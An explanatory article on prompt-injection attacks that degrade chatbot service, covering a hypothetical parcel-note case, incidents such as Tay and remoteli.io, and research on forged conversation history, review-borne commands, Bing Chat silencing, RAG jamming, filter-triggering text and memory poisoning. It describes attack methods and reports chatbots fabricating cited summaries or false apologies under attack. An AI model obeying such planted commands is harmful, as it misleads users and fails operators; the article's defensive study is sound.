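# Attacks that insert commands into chatbots to degrade service and distress users

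## What does it mean to attack a chatbot by inserting commands?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies use chatbots to track orders, explain bills and take complaints. An attacker can disrupt such a service without breaking into any computer by inserting a command, which is text placed where the chatbot will read it and may follow it as an instruction.

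Some attackers insert commands only to make the service worse for the people who use it. The chatbot refuses, stalls, rambles, or gives useless or hostile answers. Users lose time, leave without the answer they came for, or feel frustrated or anxious. This effect defines the attack, because people also insert commands for other purposes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who wants an interview and hides a sentence in a CV so that the recruiter's language model approves it.

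Security specialists call this method prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, ranks it first among risks to language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to security teams stopping most attempts before they reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that few attackers have tried. The ranking also covers every use of prompt injection, including theft, so it gives little idea of how often attackers aim only to degrade a service.

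### Who loses what

A hypothetical parcel company has a chatbot on its website that tells customers where their parcels are. Anyone who sends a parcel can type a note for the driver. In one of these notes, a stranger writes that the chatbot must tell every customer the lookup is unavailable. When the chatbot looks up a parcel, it also receives the day's delivery notes from the same depot, since these often explain a delay.

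The stranger is the attacker, the parcel company is the operator (the organisation that runs and pays for the chatbot), and the company's customers are the users. A customer who gets the false message doesn't get her answer, and she loses more time trying again or waiting in the telephone queue. If the parcel contains medicine, she may also be worried. The company pays for the useless conversation and for the staff who take her call. It probably also gets the blame, since the message appeared under its name.

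These attacks take little effort. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) reported in *Not what you've signed up for*, an early and influential study of such attacks, that their commands often worked on the first attempt. They left their spelling mistakes in to show how little care the commands required. Developers have since trained models to resist such commands, so an attacker today may need more attempts.

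Who loses most depends on the command. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that when a third party plants the command, the victim is often the person using the chatbot. But if the command makes the model do much more work, the real target may be the operator's computing bill.

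### From the note to the customer's screen

The note first goes into the company's database, which stores it as a string of characters beside a tracking number and does nothing else with it. A driver who read the note would be puzzled and carry on.

Later a customer opens the chat and asks where her parcel is. The software around the language model assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in this case that the chatbot works for the parcel company, should be polite, and should use the lookup for questions about deliveries. The conversation so far comes next, ending with the customer's question. All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

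The model has no information about today's deliveries, so the operator has given it a tool, a function in another program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The model writes a request containing the tracking number, and the software runs the lookup and adds the result to the context window. Fetching outside material before the model answers is called retrieval. The result contains the correct status (the parcel is on the van and due before four o'clock) and the depot's notes, which include the stranger's sentence.

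The model then writes its reply one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. At each step, it uses everything in the context window to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The reply ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, a marker that makes the software stop. Text in the window can therefore influence both what a reply contains and when it ends, which is how some commands cause silence or over-generation (output far longer than the request needs).

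Once the attacker's sentence is in the chatbot's context window, the most likely reply may become an apology that the lookup is unavailable. The customer sees this apology under the company's branding, even though the database promptly returned the correct status. A monitoring system that only checks whether the servers are running would show no fault.

Asking again may not help her, because the note and the false reply are both still in the context window. Greshake and colleagues found that in most of their tests, the model kept following the injected command for the rest of the conversation. They suspected that its earlier answers made it more likely to continue.

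Nor does closing the chat always end the matter. Some chatbots have a stored memory, notes that they carry over from one conversation to the next. The same researchers built a test application on the model GPT-4, gave it a simple memory, and used an injected command to make it save part of that command there. After a reset the application behaved normally. Then the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and the command took effect again. (The command was harmless: it made the chatbot talk like a pirate.)

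The stranger's sentence refers to every customer, but which customers it affects depends on how the company designed its system. Here it affects only customers of one depot, because only their conversations retrieve the note. If the lookup had fetched only the notes for the customer's own parcel, the stranger could have reached only the recipient of a single parcel.

### Why the model can take a note for an instruction

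The same sentence was harmless in the database and caused trouble only once it reached the model. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one text, rather than through separate channels. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it.

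David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. Programmers can fix SQL injection by marking a slot in the query as data, which the database engine then never executes. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than his title suggests, because the attacks are alike in their cause and his objection is about the fix, which matters more to an operator. A parcel company that has secured its database against SQL injection may well suppose that its notes field is safe, when it is safe for the database but not necessarily for a chatbot that reads it.

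The mixing begins very early in the model's processing, when it turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that geometrically rotates the embeddings of data, so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, which suggests that the confusion comes partly from the models' design and that a better design might reduce it.

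Current chatbot software labels each stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels affect a model's internal activity. They gave identical passages of web text each label in turn and trained a simple classifier on that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. In three models, the classifier still gave a probability of 79 to 88 per cent that this was user text. The label had some effect, but much less than the style. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion of tool output with user text was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

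On this evidence, models do register who is speaking, so David C's claim that a model makes no distinction at all is a little too strong. But models rely largely on cues that an attacker can imitate. The stranger at the parcel company would hardly need to imitate anything, because an operator whose lookup had really broken might put much the same sentence in its own system prompt.

Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives instructions from the system the most authority, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools. In one example, similar to the parcel case, a tool result contains an inserted command, and the model GPT-5 Mini prints the attacker's phrase instead of telling the user the next event in a schedule. A version with extra training gives the event. Such training makes models less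 likely to obey inserted commands but can't guarantee that they won't, because they can misapply the ranking they have learned.

Better ranking would not solve a further problem, which is that tool results are supposed to inform the model. If the stranger's note only stated that the lookup was out of order, without commanding anything, a model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart could still treat the note as true and pass it on. To avoid this, the model would have to detect that the claim seems inconsistent with the lookup result that has just arrived.

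### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person chatting with the chatbot supplies the command. In indirect injection, a third party places the command in a page, document, message or recording that the chatbot processes. The parcel note is an indirect injection because the stranger supplies the command without opening the chat, and the customer never sees the note.

In attacks on service, who is harmed depends largely on whether the injection is direct or indirect. A customer who types the stranger's sentence into her own chat spoils that chat. She might embarrass the company with a screenshot or run up its costs, but other customers are unaffected unless the chatbot shares a memory between them. In indirect injection, one person writes the command and someone else suffers the result, and a single text can affect everyone whose question leads the chatbot to retrieve it.

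A few cases fall between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that adds a hidden command to any text a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into a chatbot, the command arrives with the authority of a user's message, although a stranger wrote it. If we classify attacks by who wrote the command, this is indirect injection, and the user is its victim.

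### Flooding, jailbreaking and data theft

The familiar way to take down an online service is to flood it with more requests than its servers can handle. The attacker has to keep sending traffic, and the defenders can measure it and block its sources. At the parcel company, the stranger sent only one parcel. Every later request comes from a real customer, in normal numbers, so blocking those requests would deny customers the service, as the attacker intended. An inserted command may also overload the servers under ordinary traffic if it multiplies the work needed for each answer.

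People also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, a mistake that Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained of seeing repeatedly. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Blue41, a security site hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others. The stranger's command produces only a polite apology for an unavailable lookup, which is not forbidden and which a filter (a separate check that blocks harmful or hostile text) is not meant to stop. Commands that make a chatbot insult people come closer to jailbreaking, because developers try to prevent such language.

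Data theft may use the same opening as the parcel note, but it also needs a way to send the data to the attacker. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an injected command made Microsoft's Bing Chat coax a user into giving his real name and then offer him a link with the name built into its address, so that clicking it would send the name to the attacker. An operator can interrupt an attack like that by, for instance, restricting the addresses to which the chatbot may link. This defense doesn't work against the parcel note, because the damage is done once the customer reads the reply, and the company cannot stop the chatbot from replying to customers without shutting it down.

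## How do hostile commands get in, and has it happened in practice?

A hostile command can enter through any input the chatbot accepts, such as a customer's message, a stranger's review or sound picked up by a microphone. These routes differ in what the attacker must control and in how many other people are affected. Pranksters, advertisers and programmers looking for free computing have publicly tried several of them. Deliberate attempts to harm a service's users are much harder to find.

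### The chat box

An attacker can type commands into the chat box, which requires control of only his own messages. On a shop's website, this usually spoils only his own conversation. But when a chatbot answers in public, everyone who follows it sees the response to his command.

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to write like a 19-year-old American and learn from the people it talked to. Some users sent it racist and sexist remarks, and it soon posted similar ones in its replies to others. Often they had only asked it to repeat a sentence. Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Apparently without being attacked, Tay got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that someone was too fast and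 should take a rest. The tweets reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

The first episode, involving Tay, was an attack that ended the service for everyone, but inserted commands were only part of it. Users inserted commands by asking Tay to repeat sentences, but Tay also picked up offensive opinions from the conversations it learned from, which is closer to corrupting a system's training.

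The next well-known case was prompt injection in the full sense. In September 2022 a recruitment startup, remoteli.io, was running a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to reply automatically to any tweet mentioning remote work. According to Willison, users began on 15 September to add commands to their tweets that told the bot to ignore its instructions and write something else. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that they made it repeat ridiculous and embarrassing phrases. According to Gizmodo, some users got it to accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and others got it to threaten the US president. The replies appeared under the startup's name and embarrassed it. Job seekers probably lost little, since the bot mainly advertised a website they could still visit.

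In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, failed to get help from the parcel company DPD's chatbot or to reach a person through it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about how bad it was, and also got it to swear, although it had told him that it wasn't allowed to. He posted the results on 18 January and they spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot, which seemed to be back by 22 January.

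Beauchamp got the chatbot to break one of its rules, so this was technically a mild direct injection. But the service had already failed him, and his requests didn't change anyone else's answers. Other customers lost the AI part for a few days because DPD turned it off. A comment published by the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the episode to DPD launching its chatbot without adequate oversight, which seems fairer than calling Beauchamp an attacker.

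### Shop chatbots that write code

In the spring of 2026, people on social media showed each other how to make customer-service chatbots do unrelated work. In several posts, Amazon's chatbot wrote a short program to list the Fibonacci numbers and gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO magazine reproduced this behavior on Amazon's chatbot (*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026).

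A more famous example, from the restaurant chain Chipotle, is disputed. The company told CIO that the viral post was Photoshopped and that its chatbot, Pepper, did not use generative AI and could not write code. Chipotle did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use, and the person who seems to have posted the example first did not reply to the magazine. Two weeks earlier, CX Foundation (2026), a site about customer service, had reported that Chipotle had fixed the problem.

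Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* also contradicts the company. It reports that developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with the server, and that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a coding program. Chipotle then changed its system to block them. If this is right, Pepper could write code, though the viral picture might still be fake. The Amazon example is more reliable because journalists reproduced it themselves.

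Dezendorf told Gizmodo that his project began as a joke but caught on because people can't afford the AI tools they want. In the CIO article, Justin St-Maurice, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, doubts that many people will bother, since anyone can open a free ChatGPT account. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, replies that free accounts soon run into limits, while shop chatbots often have none.

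These users want the chatbot to work well for them at someone else's expense. One lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. He and the other legal experts interviewed thought it was unlikely to count as criminal hacking, although Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use. The operator pays for the extra work, but other customers notice nothing unless the cost or load grows large enough to affect the service. "Misuse" is therefore a better term than "an attack on users", even when the method is prompt injection.

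### Forged conversation history

Soltan bypassed the chat window and sent requests straight to the server. An attacker who can do this may also be able to change the earlier conversation, which the software has to keep for the model's next reply. Some chatbots store this history in the visitor's browser, which sends all of it back with every new message. A visitor can edit the history before sending it, adding a reply that the chatbot never gave or a message that seems to come from the operator.

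In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how common this flaw is. They examined 17 third-party plugins that let website owners install a chatbot without much technical knowledge. In an archive of web pages from August 2024, they found these plugins on 10,417 websites, including those of universities, local governments and international airports. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474. The researchers left out more expensive products such as Zendesk, so their results mostly describe small organisations.

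Many of these chatbots had stopped working without being attacked. When the team visited 200 of the sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Another 37 displayed one that didn't work, and in 13 of those cases the owner had used up an OpenAI allowance. A customer who finds an unresponsive chatbot on a small website therefore has more reason to suspect neglect than an attack.

Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which carry the most authority. The plugins' control panels did not display the forgeries, so a site owner who looked there would have seen nothing wrong.

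To test how much control this gives an attacker, the researchers tried to make live chatbots reveal their system prompts. They chose 300 websites at random from those using the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1 per cent of them, a forged system message on 56 per cent and a forged reply from the chatbot on 55 per cent. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 sites, or 73 per cent.

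They then built a copy of such a chatbot for a shop selling water bottles and ran it on 11 commercial models. In one test they tried to make it write a computer program, which is a fair measure of whether a command can divert a chatbot from its assigned task. They repeated each attempt ten times. The table gives the share of attempts that worked on the five OpenAI models, the only ones tested that accept system messages mid-conversation.

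| Operator's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged reply from the chatbot | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets no strict limits on other tasks | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Forbids unrelated tasks | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Also forbids coding by name | 24% | 0% | 0% |

About a third of the system prompts the team collected from live sites resembled the one in the first row, and another third resembled the one in the second. The zeros in the last column do not hold for every model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the program every time an ordinary message told it to when the system prompt set no strict limits.

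Forgery makes a command far more likely to work, but the command still changes only the attacker's own conversation. An attack can affect other people when the chatbot has tools that act outside the chat. Kaya and colleagues gave their test chatbot a tool that posts notices to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and tried to make the chatbot post a harmful link in a channel that the whole staff could read. An ordinary user message worked in every attempt on all three Gemini models, but almost never on the OpenAI models. This tool was rare in practice. In April 2025, the team found it switched on in only ten chatbots that used the most popular plugin.

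The researchers told the developers about the forgery flaw in October 2024. By December, the makers of the most popular plugin had moved the chat history to their own server. Roughly half of the 8,000 affected websites used that plugin, so the 8,000 figure overstates the number still exposed. The second most popular plugin still accepted forged messages because some of its features depend on editing the history, but it now logs a warning. The other developers had either not replied or not yet fixed the flaw.

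### Reviews and other web pages

An attacker needs permission to post on a page that the chatbot reads to plant a command that reaches other customers. On many shopping sites, they can do this by writing a review. The command stays on the page until somebody removes it.

Of the 17 plugins, 15 came with a scraper, a program that copies a website's text into the chatbot's store of knowledge. The scrapers copied all visible text, including customers' reviews as well as the owner's product descriptions. Many run again at regular intervals, so a new review may reach the chatbot without anyone at the shop having read it.

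Kaya and colleagues wanted to find out how many real shops had this problem without planting commands on other people's websites. They picked 100 online shops at random from those with a working chatbot on the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of these shops' chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the review.

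The paper's abstract gives this as about 13 per cent of e-commerce websites. That is too broad, because all 100 shops had the same chatbot plugin and most online shops may have none. Among shops with the plugin, the real share could well be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to talk about individual customers. The researchers also looked only at reviews and comments, but a scraper may also pick up guest articles, community pages and old support threads.

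Whether the chatbot obeys a command in a review depends partly on how the plugin passes the review to the model. Seven plugins inserted scraped text as a system message instead of labelling it as tool output, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the operator's instructions.

In the simulated water-bottle shop, the team added a comment to a product page with a hostile command for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and present the results to any customer who asked about the product. When the software appended the scraped page to the system prompt, the chatbot followed the command in 28 to 41 per cent of attempts on average, depending on the other settings. When the software labelled the page as tool output, the rate fell to 6 to 13 per cent. Among the models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku never followed the command, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in most attempts.

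All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. None of the tests tried to make a chatbot refuse, stall or insult a customer, so the study's percentages aren't success rates for attacks on service. A command to refuse might work more often than the one for the rival brand, because the chatbot wouldn't have to call a tool and already refuses some requests.

### Emails, invitations and sound

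Some assistants read their user's email or calendar, so an attacker needs only the user's address to send them commands. The message affects the person who receives it, and the attacker can send copies to any number of people. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on Google's assistant Gemini using calendar invitations. It is hard to know how often this happens in practice, because private mailboxes could hold many such commands that outsiders never see. Google names emails and documents as possible carriers of commands, but surveyed public websites because they are much easier to observe.

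A voice assistant takes commands through its microphone, so an attacker has to make a sound near it. Someone who can broadcast that sound may reach thousands of homes at once. In the best-known case, Burger King released a 15-second television commercial on 12 April 2017 in which an actor spoke the phrase that wakes Google Home, a smart speaker, and asked what the Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers near a television playing the commercial began to read out the Wikipedia article about the burger. A week earlier, someone using what appears to be the user name of Burger King's marketing chief had rewritten the article's first line to sound like an advertisement.

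Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other people soon changed the article. One version listed cyanide as an ingredient, the news agency AP reported, and another called the Whopper the chain's worst hamburger product. Wikipedia's editors locked the article, and by that afternoon Google had stopped its speakers from reacting to the commercial. Burger King broadcast two altered versions of the commercial that evening, according to the Dayton Daily News.

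The commercial inserted a command into devices for publicity, without their owners' agreement. The speakers answered a spoken question, as Google had built them to do, but could not tell that the voice came from a television. The changes to Wikipedia contained false statements but no commands. Neither trick was prompt injection as people now use the term. An ordinary television news report had already triggered the same weakness by accident, causing some of Amazon's Alexa devices to order dollhouses.

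### Surveys of the open web

In 2026, two security teams published the results of searching public websites for commands aimed at AI systems. Google's researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages each month. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and then checked the remaining cases by hand. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection that quoted examples. The rest included jokes, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, hidden advertising, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of commands to steal data or delete files.

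Google reports that the malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but not how large it was at the start or what share belonged to each group. The archive also leaves out most social media, where people have found such commands too.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, breaks down attackers' aims by share. The most common aim, at 28.6 per cent, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, for example by adding a recipe for flan to its answer. Destroying data came second at 14.2 per cent, and getting past automated moderation third at 9.5 per cent.

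The first figure is the best available estimate of how many of these commands aim at disruption, but it is probably too low. Unit 42 also found a page with a command for models to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and another with a command meant to crash the computer by starting endless copies of a process. It counts these under separate aims and gives no percentages for them. It also doesn't state how many cases it examined. The three published shares are close to six, three and two out of 21, so they may rest on very few cases.

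Both teams counted commands placed on pages, whether or not any AI system followed them. Google thought the file-deleting command it found was unlikely to work and that most people writing such commands were experimenting or joking. The most elaborate page in the Unit 42 collection contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement, but the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real automated reviewer. This fits the small number of incidents OWASP found on record.

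### Keeping AI systems out, and sabotage

Some people who put commands on websites are trying to protect their own work. Many pages ask AI systems not to read them. Google found one that goes further, luring them to a second page that sends endless text and never finishes loading. Its author may only want to punish companies that copy websites without permission, but the page could also trap an assistant fetching it for someone who wants to know what it says, leaving that person with a long wait or an error.

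Security writers disagree about how to classify commands that keep AI systems away. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* classes them as malicious, as a form of denial of service. Google reserves the word "malicious" for theft and destruction. Unit 42 treats most such commands as harmless but rates a command as more serious when it makes an assistant refuse to process the page, for instance by setting off its safety filters on purpose. It seems reasonable to classify a command by what it does. A request to stay away leaves the assistant free to tell its user that the site's owner doesn't want AI visitors, but a trap that wastes the assistant's time is an attack, even if the owner has a fair grievance.

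A command on a web page can protect the reader. The Unit 42 article begins with a request that AI agents treat the commands it quotes as examples and not follow them. A search for text addressed to AI systems would also find this request, so a raw count of inserted commands is a poor measure of how many are hostile.

Sabotage for its own sake is the motive with the least evidence. Some websites do contain commands to delete a database or crash a machine, but most of the people who wrote them seem to have been playing. A rival planting a hostile comment on a competitor's product page appears only in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues. Tay's users came closest to sabotage, but they acted openly, on a public account. No public case resembles the parcel note, in which a stranger secretly makes a company's chatbot fail its customers.

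Such attacks may be rare because they earn the attacker nothing. They would also be easy to miss. Of the 15 plugins that scraped third-party text, 13 did not record in their control panels what the chatbot retrieved before answering. If a review made one of those chatbots turn customers away, the owner would see their questions and the unhelpful replies in the log, but nothing linking them to the review.

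## How can a command make a chatbot refuse, fall silent or answer uselessly?

The parcel company's customers get a false apology because the model repeats what a stranger wrote. A command can also disrupt the model's search for information before it answers, or trigger a filter that blocks the conversation. The hardest commands to notice let the chatbot keep answering fluently while saying nothing useful.

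### The tests on Bing Chat

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues tried several ways to disable Bing Chat, a GPT-4 chatbot built into Microsoft's search engine. They hid each command in a web page on their own computer and opened the page in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read it from a sidebar. This put no other users at risk, and the researchers did not have to get a search engine to find the page.

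One command required the model to complete a time-consuming task before answering any request. The command could be short because it described a loop of steps for the model to repeat. The user saw none of this work, and Bing Chat often timed out without answering.

Another command silenced the chatbot by exploiting a fault that Twitter users had discovered. Bing Chat could not repeat the end-of-sequence token, which ends a reply, and left any sentence with the token in the middle unfinished. The researchers commanded the model to start every sentence with this token. Bing Chat then often displayed links to its search results with no text.

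The model chose when to search the web and wrote the search terms, so an attacker could interfere at several points. The simplest attack was a command not to search. It often worked, though not consistently, and when it did, the model had little to draw on beyond its training.

A subtler command let the search go ahead but required the model to replace every letter in the search terms with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a". Bing Chat usually displayed its search terms, but a user who glanced at them would have seen nothing wrong. The search returned useless results, and sometimes the chatbot then made up an answer to the original question and cited an unrelated page as its source.

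The researchers also damaged the search results by commanding the model to insert an invisible character throughout them before using them. This took time and made the answers worse. When a user asked for a summary of an article, the model could guess the subject if the web address contained keywords. Otherwise it might invent the summary.

The commands that corrupted the search could do more harm than the one that silenced the chatbot. Users who get no answer know that something has gone wrong, but they may never find out that a summary with a citation was invented.

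Greshake and colleagues describe these results only with words such as "often" and "sometimes". They did not measure success rates, which would have depended on what the user asked and how the conversation continued. They had no control over Bing Chat's settings, and Microsoft kept changing the product and has since replaced it with Copilot, so nobody can repeat the tests on the same system. The silencing command relied on a particular fault that a developer can repair. The other commands needed only a model that follows instructions on a web page, and newer models still do that some of the time.

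### One document that blocks one question

In the Bing Chat tests, the page with the command was already open. To stop a chatbot from answering a particular question, an attacker must get it to retrieve his text whenever someone asks that question. The text must then make the model refuse, even though the chatbot has also retrieved genuine documents that contain the answer.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document can make a chatbot refuse to answer. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot answers with the help of retrieved documents. They call the attack jamming and suggest that a business owner, for example, could use it to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary, or an employee could use it to hide customers' complaints from a manager. A refusal suits these purposes better than a lie because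 it contains no false claim to check, and chatbots often refuse for ordinary reasons.

A retrieval system turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. It does the same with the user's question and picks the documents whose numbers are closest, five in most of these tests. An attacker can exploit this by copying the question into the beginning of his document. The systems retrieved more than 97 per cent of the planted documents for the intended question and never retrieved one for a different question in the test, so people who asked about anything else would have noticed nothing.

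The rest of the document has to influence the chatbot's answer more than the four genuine documents do. The researchers compared three ways of writing it, using 100 questions on a collection of Wikipedia articles and 100 on a collection of web pages. They counted a question as jammed if the chatbot answered it before they planted the document but not after.

The first method was a plain command to ignore the other documents and give a set refusal. At best, it jammed 90 per cent of questions. It usually worked better when the chatbot had to say it lacked information than when it had to say that an answer would be harmful or misleading. With one model, Mistral, the last two refusals sometimes jammed fewer than one question in ten.

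In the second method, GPT-4 wrote a passage to make the question seem unanswerable, usually without including a command. One passage stated that the ownership of a Las Vegas hotel was complex and often undisclosed. The method was much less effective, with success rates between 1 and 53 per cent.

The third method was automated trial and error. A computer started with a row of 50 exclamation marks, replaced them one at a time with random words or parts of words, and put the question to the chatbot after each change. It kept whichever version brought the answer closest to a refusal. The finished text was gibberish, but it jammed between 28 and 73 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the collection. After one attack, a user who asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* were on Amazon got a long apology saying that the documents did not mention the number.

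The gibberish contains no command, so it may still work on a model trained to ignore commands in documents. Shafran and colleagues tested this with StruQ, a method that trains models to separate instructions from data. On one version of Llama 3, StruQ cut the plain command's success rate from 55 to 15 per cent, while the gibberish's rate rose from 35 to 40 per cent. The test used only 20 questions, so the small rise means little, but StruQ clearly did not stop the gibberish.

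The trial-and-error method is less practical than its success rates suggest. It took an average of 160 rounds, each with 32 new versions, or about 5,000 questions to the chatbot for a single planted document. An operator would almost certainly notice that many questions from one visitor. Software can also easily recognise the gibberish as unnatural text, whereas a plain command reads like ordinary language.

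The attacker also has to know how users will word the question. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the systems still retrieved most of the planted documents, but the jamming rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent. Differences in wording therefore protect people who type their own questions, but this does little for customers who click on a website's suggested questions, because the attacker can copy the exact wording.

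Most of the models in these tests were small and free to download. Documents tuned on small models jammed at most 13 per cent of questions when tried on larger ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Tuning a document directly against GPT-4o worked for one question out of ten, and against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash for three out of ten. All these models are now old. The results show that the attack can work on large commercial models but give little idea of how often it would work today.

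Shafran and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 7B, which one benchmark rated the most trustworthy and least toxic of the small models they compared, was the easiest to jam. They suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. That is plausible, but they compared only three models, and most of the other safety benchmarks had no clear relation to how easily a model was jammed.

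### Setting off the safety filter

During the same tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place, although nobody had attacked it. The question had set off Google's filter for sexually explicit content. Engineers call this kind of mistake a false positive, and an attacker can cause one deliberately.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short pieces of text that would make a filter reject any harmless request they were added to. Their method starts with an openly harmful sentence, which the filter is almost certain to block. A program then swaps and deletes words, keeping versions that are shorter and look more innocent but still trigger the filter. The resulting text looks like nonsense, and a person reading the request would probably take it for a typing error.

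The main target was Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes for anyone to download. Inserting about 30 characters was enough to make it block more than 97 per cent of harmless requests, which included general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Short requests were the easiest to block, which is a problem for customer service, where a typical question is a sentence or two.

The researchers got these results by using the filter's internal parameters, which are public. When they could only send it text and watch how it reacted, they still got it to block about 86 per cent of requests by adding text at the beginning or end, and 51 per cent by adding text in a random position. Llama Guard 3 was also more vulnerable than the first version of Llama Guard, so Meta's improvements had not solved the problem.

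GPT-4o did much better, rejecting fewer than 16 per cent of harmless requests under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to reason. That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4o does not work through a problem at length before answering, as later reasoning models do. The comparison is also uneven, because Llama Guard is a separate filter, while the researchers measured how often GPT-4o itself refused. Putting a filter like Llama Guard in front of a stronger model would not remove the filter's weakness.

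The hardest part for the attacker is getting the text into other people's requests. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's chat program adds some standard wording to each request. The attacker changes that wording, either through a security flaw in the program or by persuading the user to download a doctored version. Someone with this access could instead crash the program, but a crash would be easier to notice. Users who see a safety refusal may think they phrased something badly.

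An attacker might find it easier to put the text in a retrieved document, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If the parcel company's filter checked the delivery notes together with the customer's question, one note containing such text could block every conversation that retrieved it. The company's records would then suggest that the filter had stopped something harmful, and staff might see no reason to investigate.

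Making the filter less sensitive would let more harmful text through. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing countermeasures on the filters. Both made the attack less successful, but the filters then caught fewer than 30 per cent of the requests they should have blocked.

### Commands that stay in memory

All these attacks stop working once the harmful text leaves the context window. But a command saved in the chatbot's long-term memory can return in later conversations, as it did in the test application that Greshake and colleagues built. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, did the same with ChatGPT.

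OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT a memory for facts about the user, such as a name or a favourite food, and had switched it on by default. The model could save a memory by calling a tool. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post about the new feature, describes Rehberger trying to make the model save memories using text the user had not written.

He succeeded with a Google document that the user had connected to the chat and with an uploaded picture. When he put the commands on a web page, ChatGPT read them but at first would not save anything, and he got around this only some of the time. He also found that a document could make ChatGPT delete all of a user's memories or save dozens of false ones at once.

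Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes an attack that stopped ChatGPT from answering one user's questions. A document made the model save a memory that the user preferred to have every question answered with an apology about maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that apology whatever the user asked, including in new conversations. The only sign of the attack was a small notice, shown at the time of saving, that ChatGPT had updated its memory.

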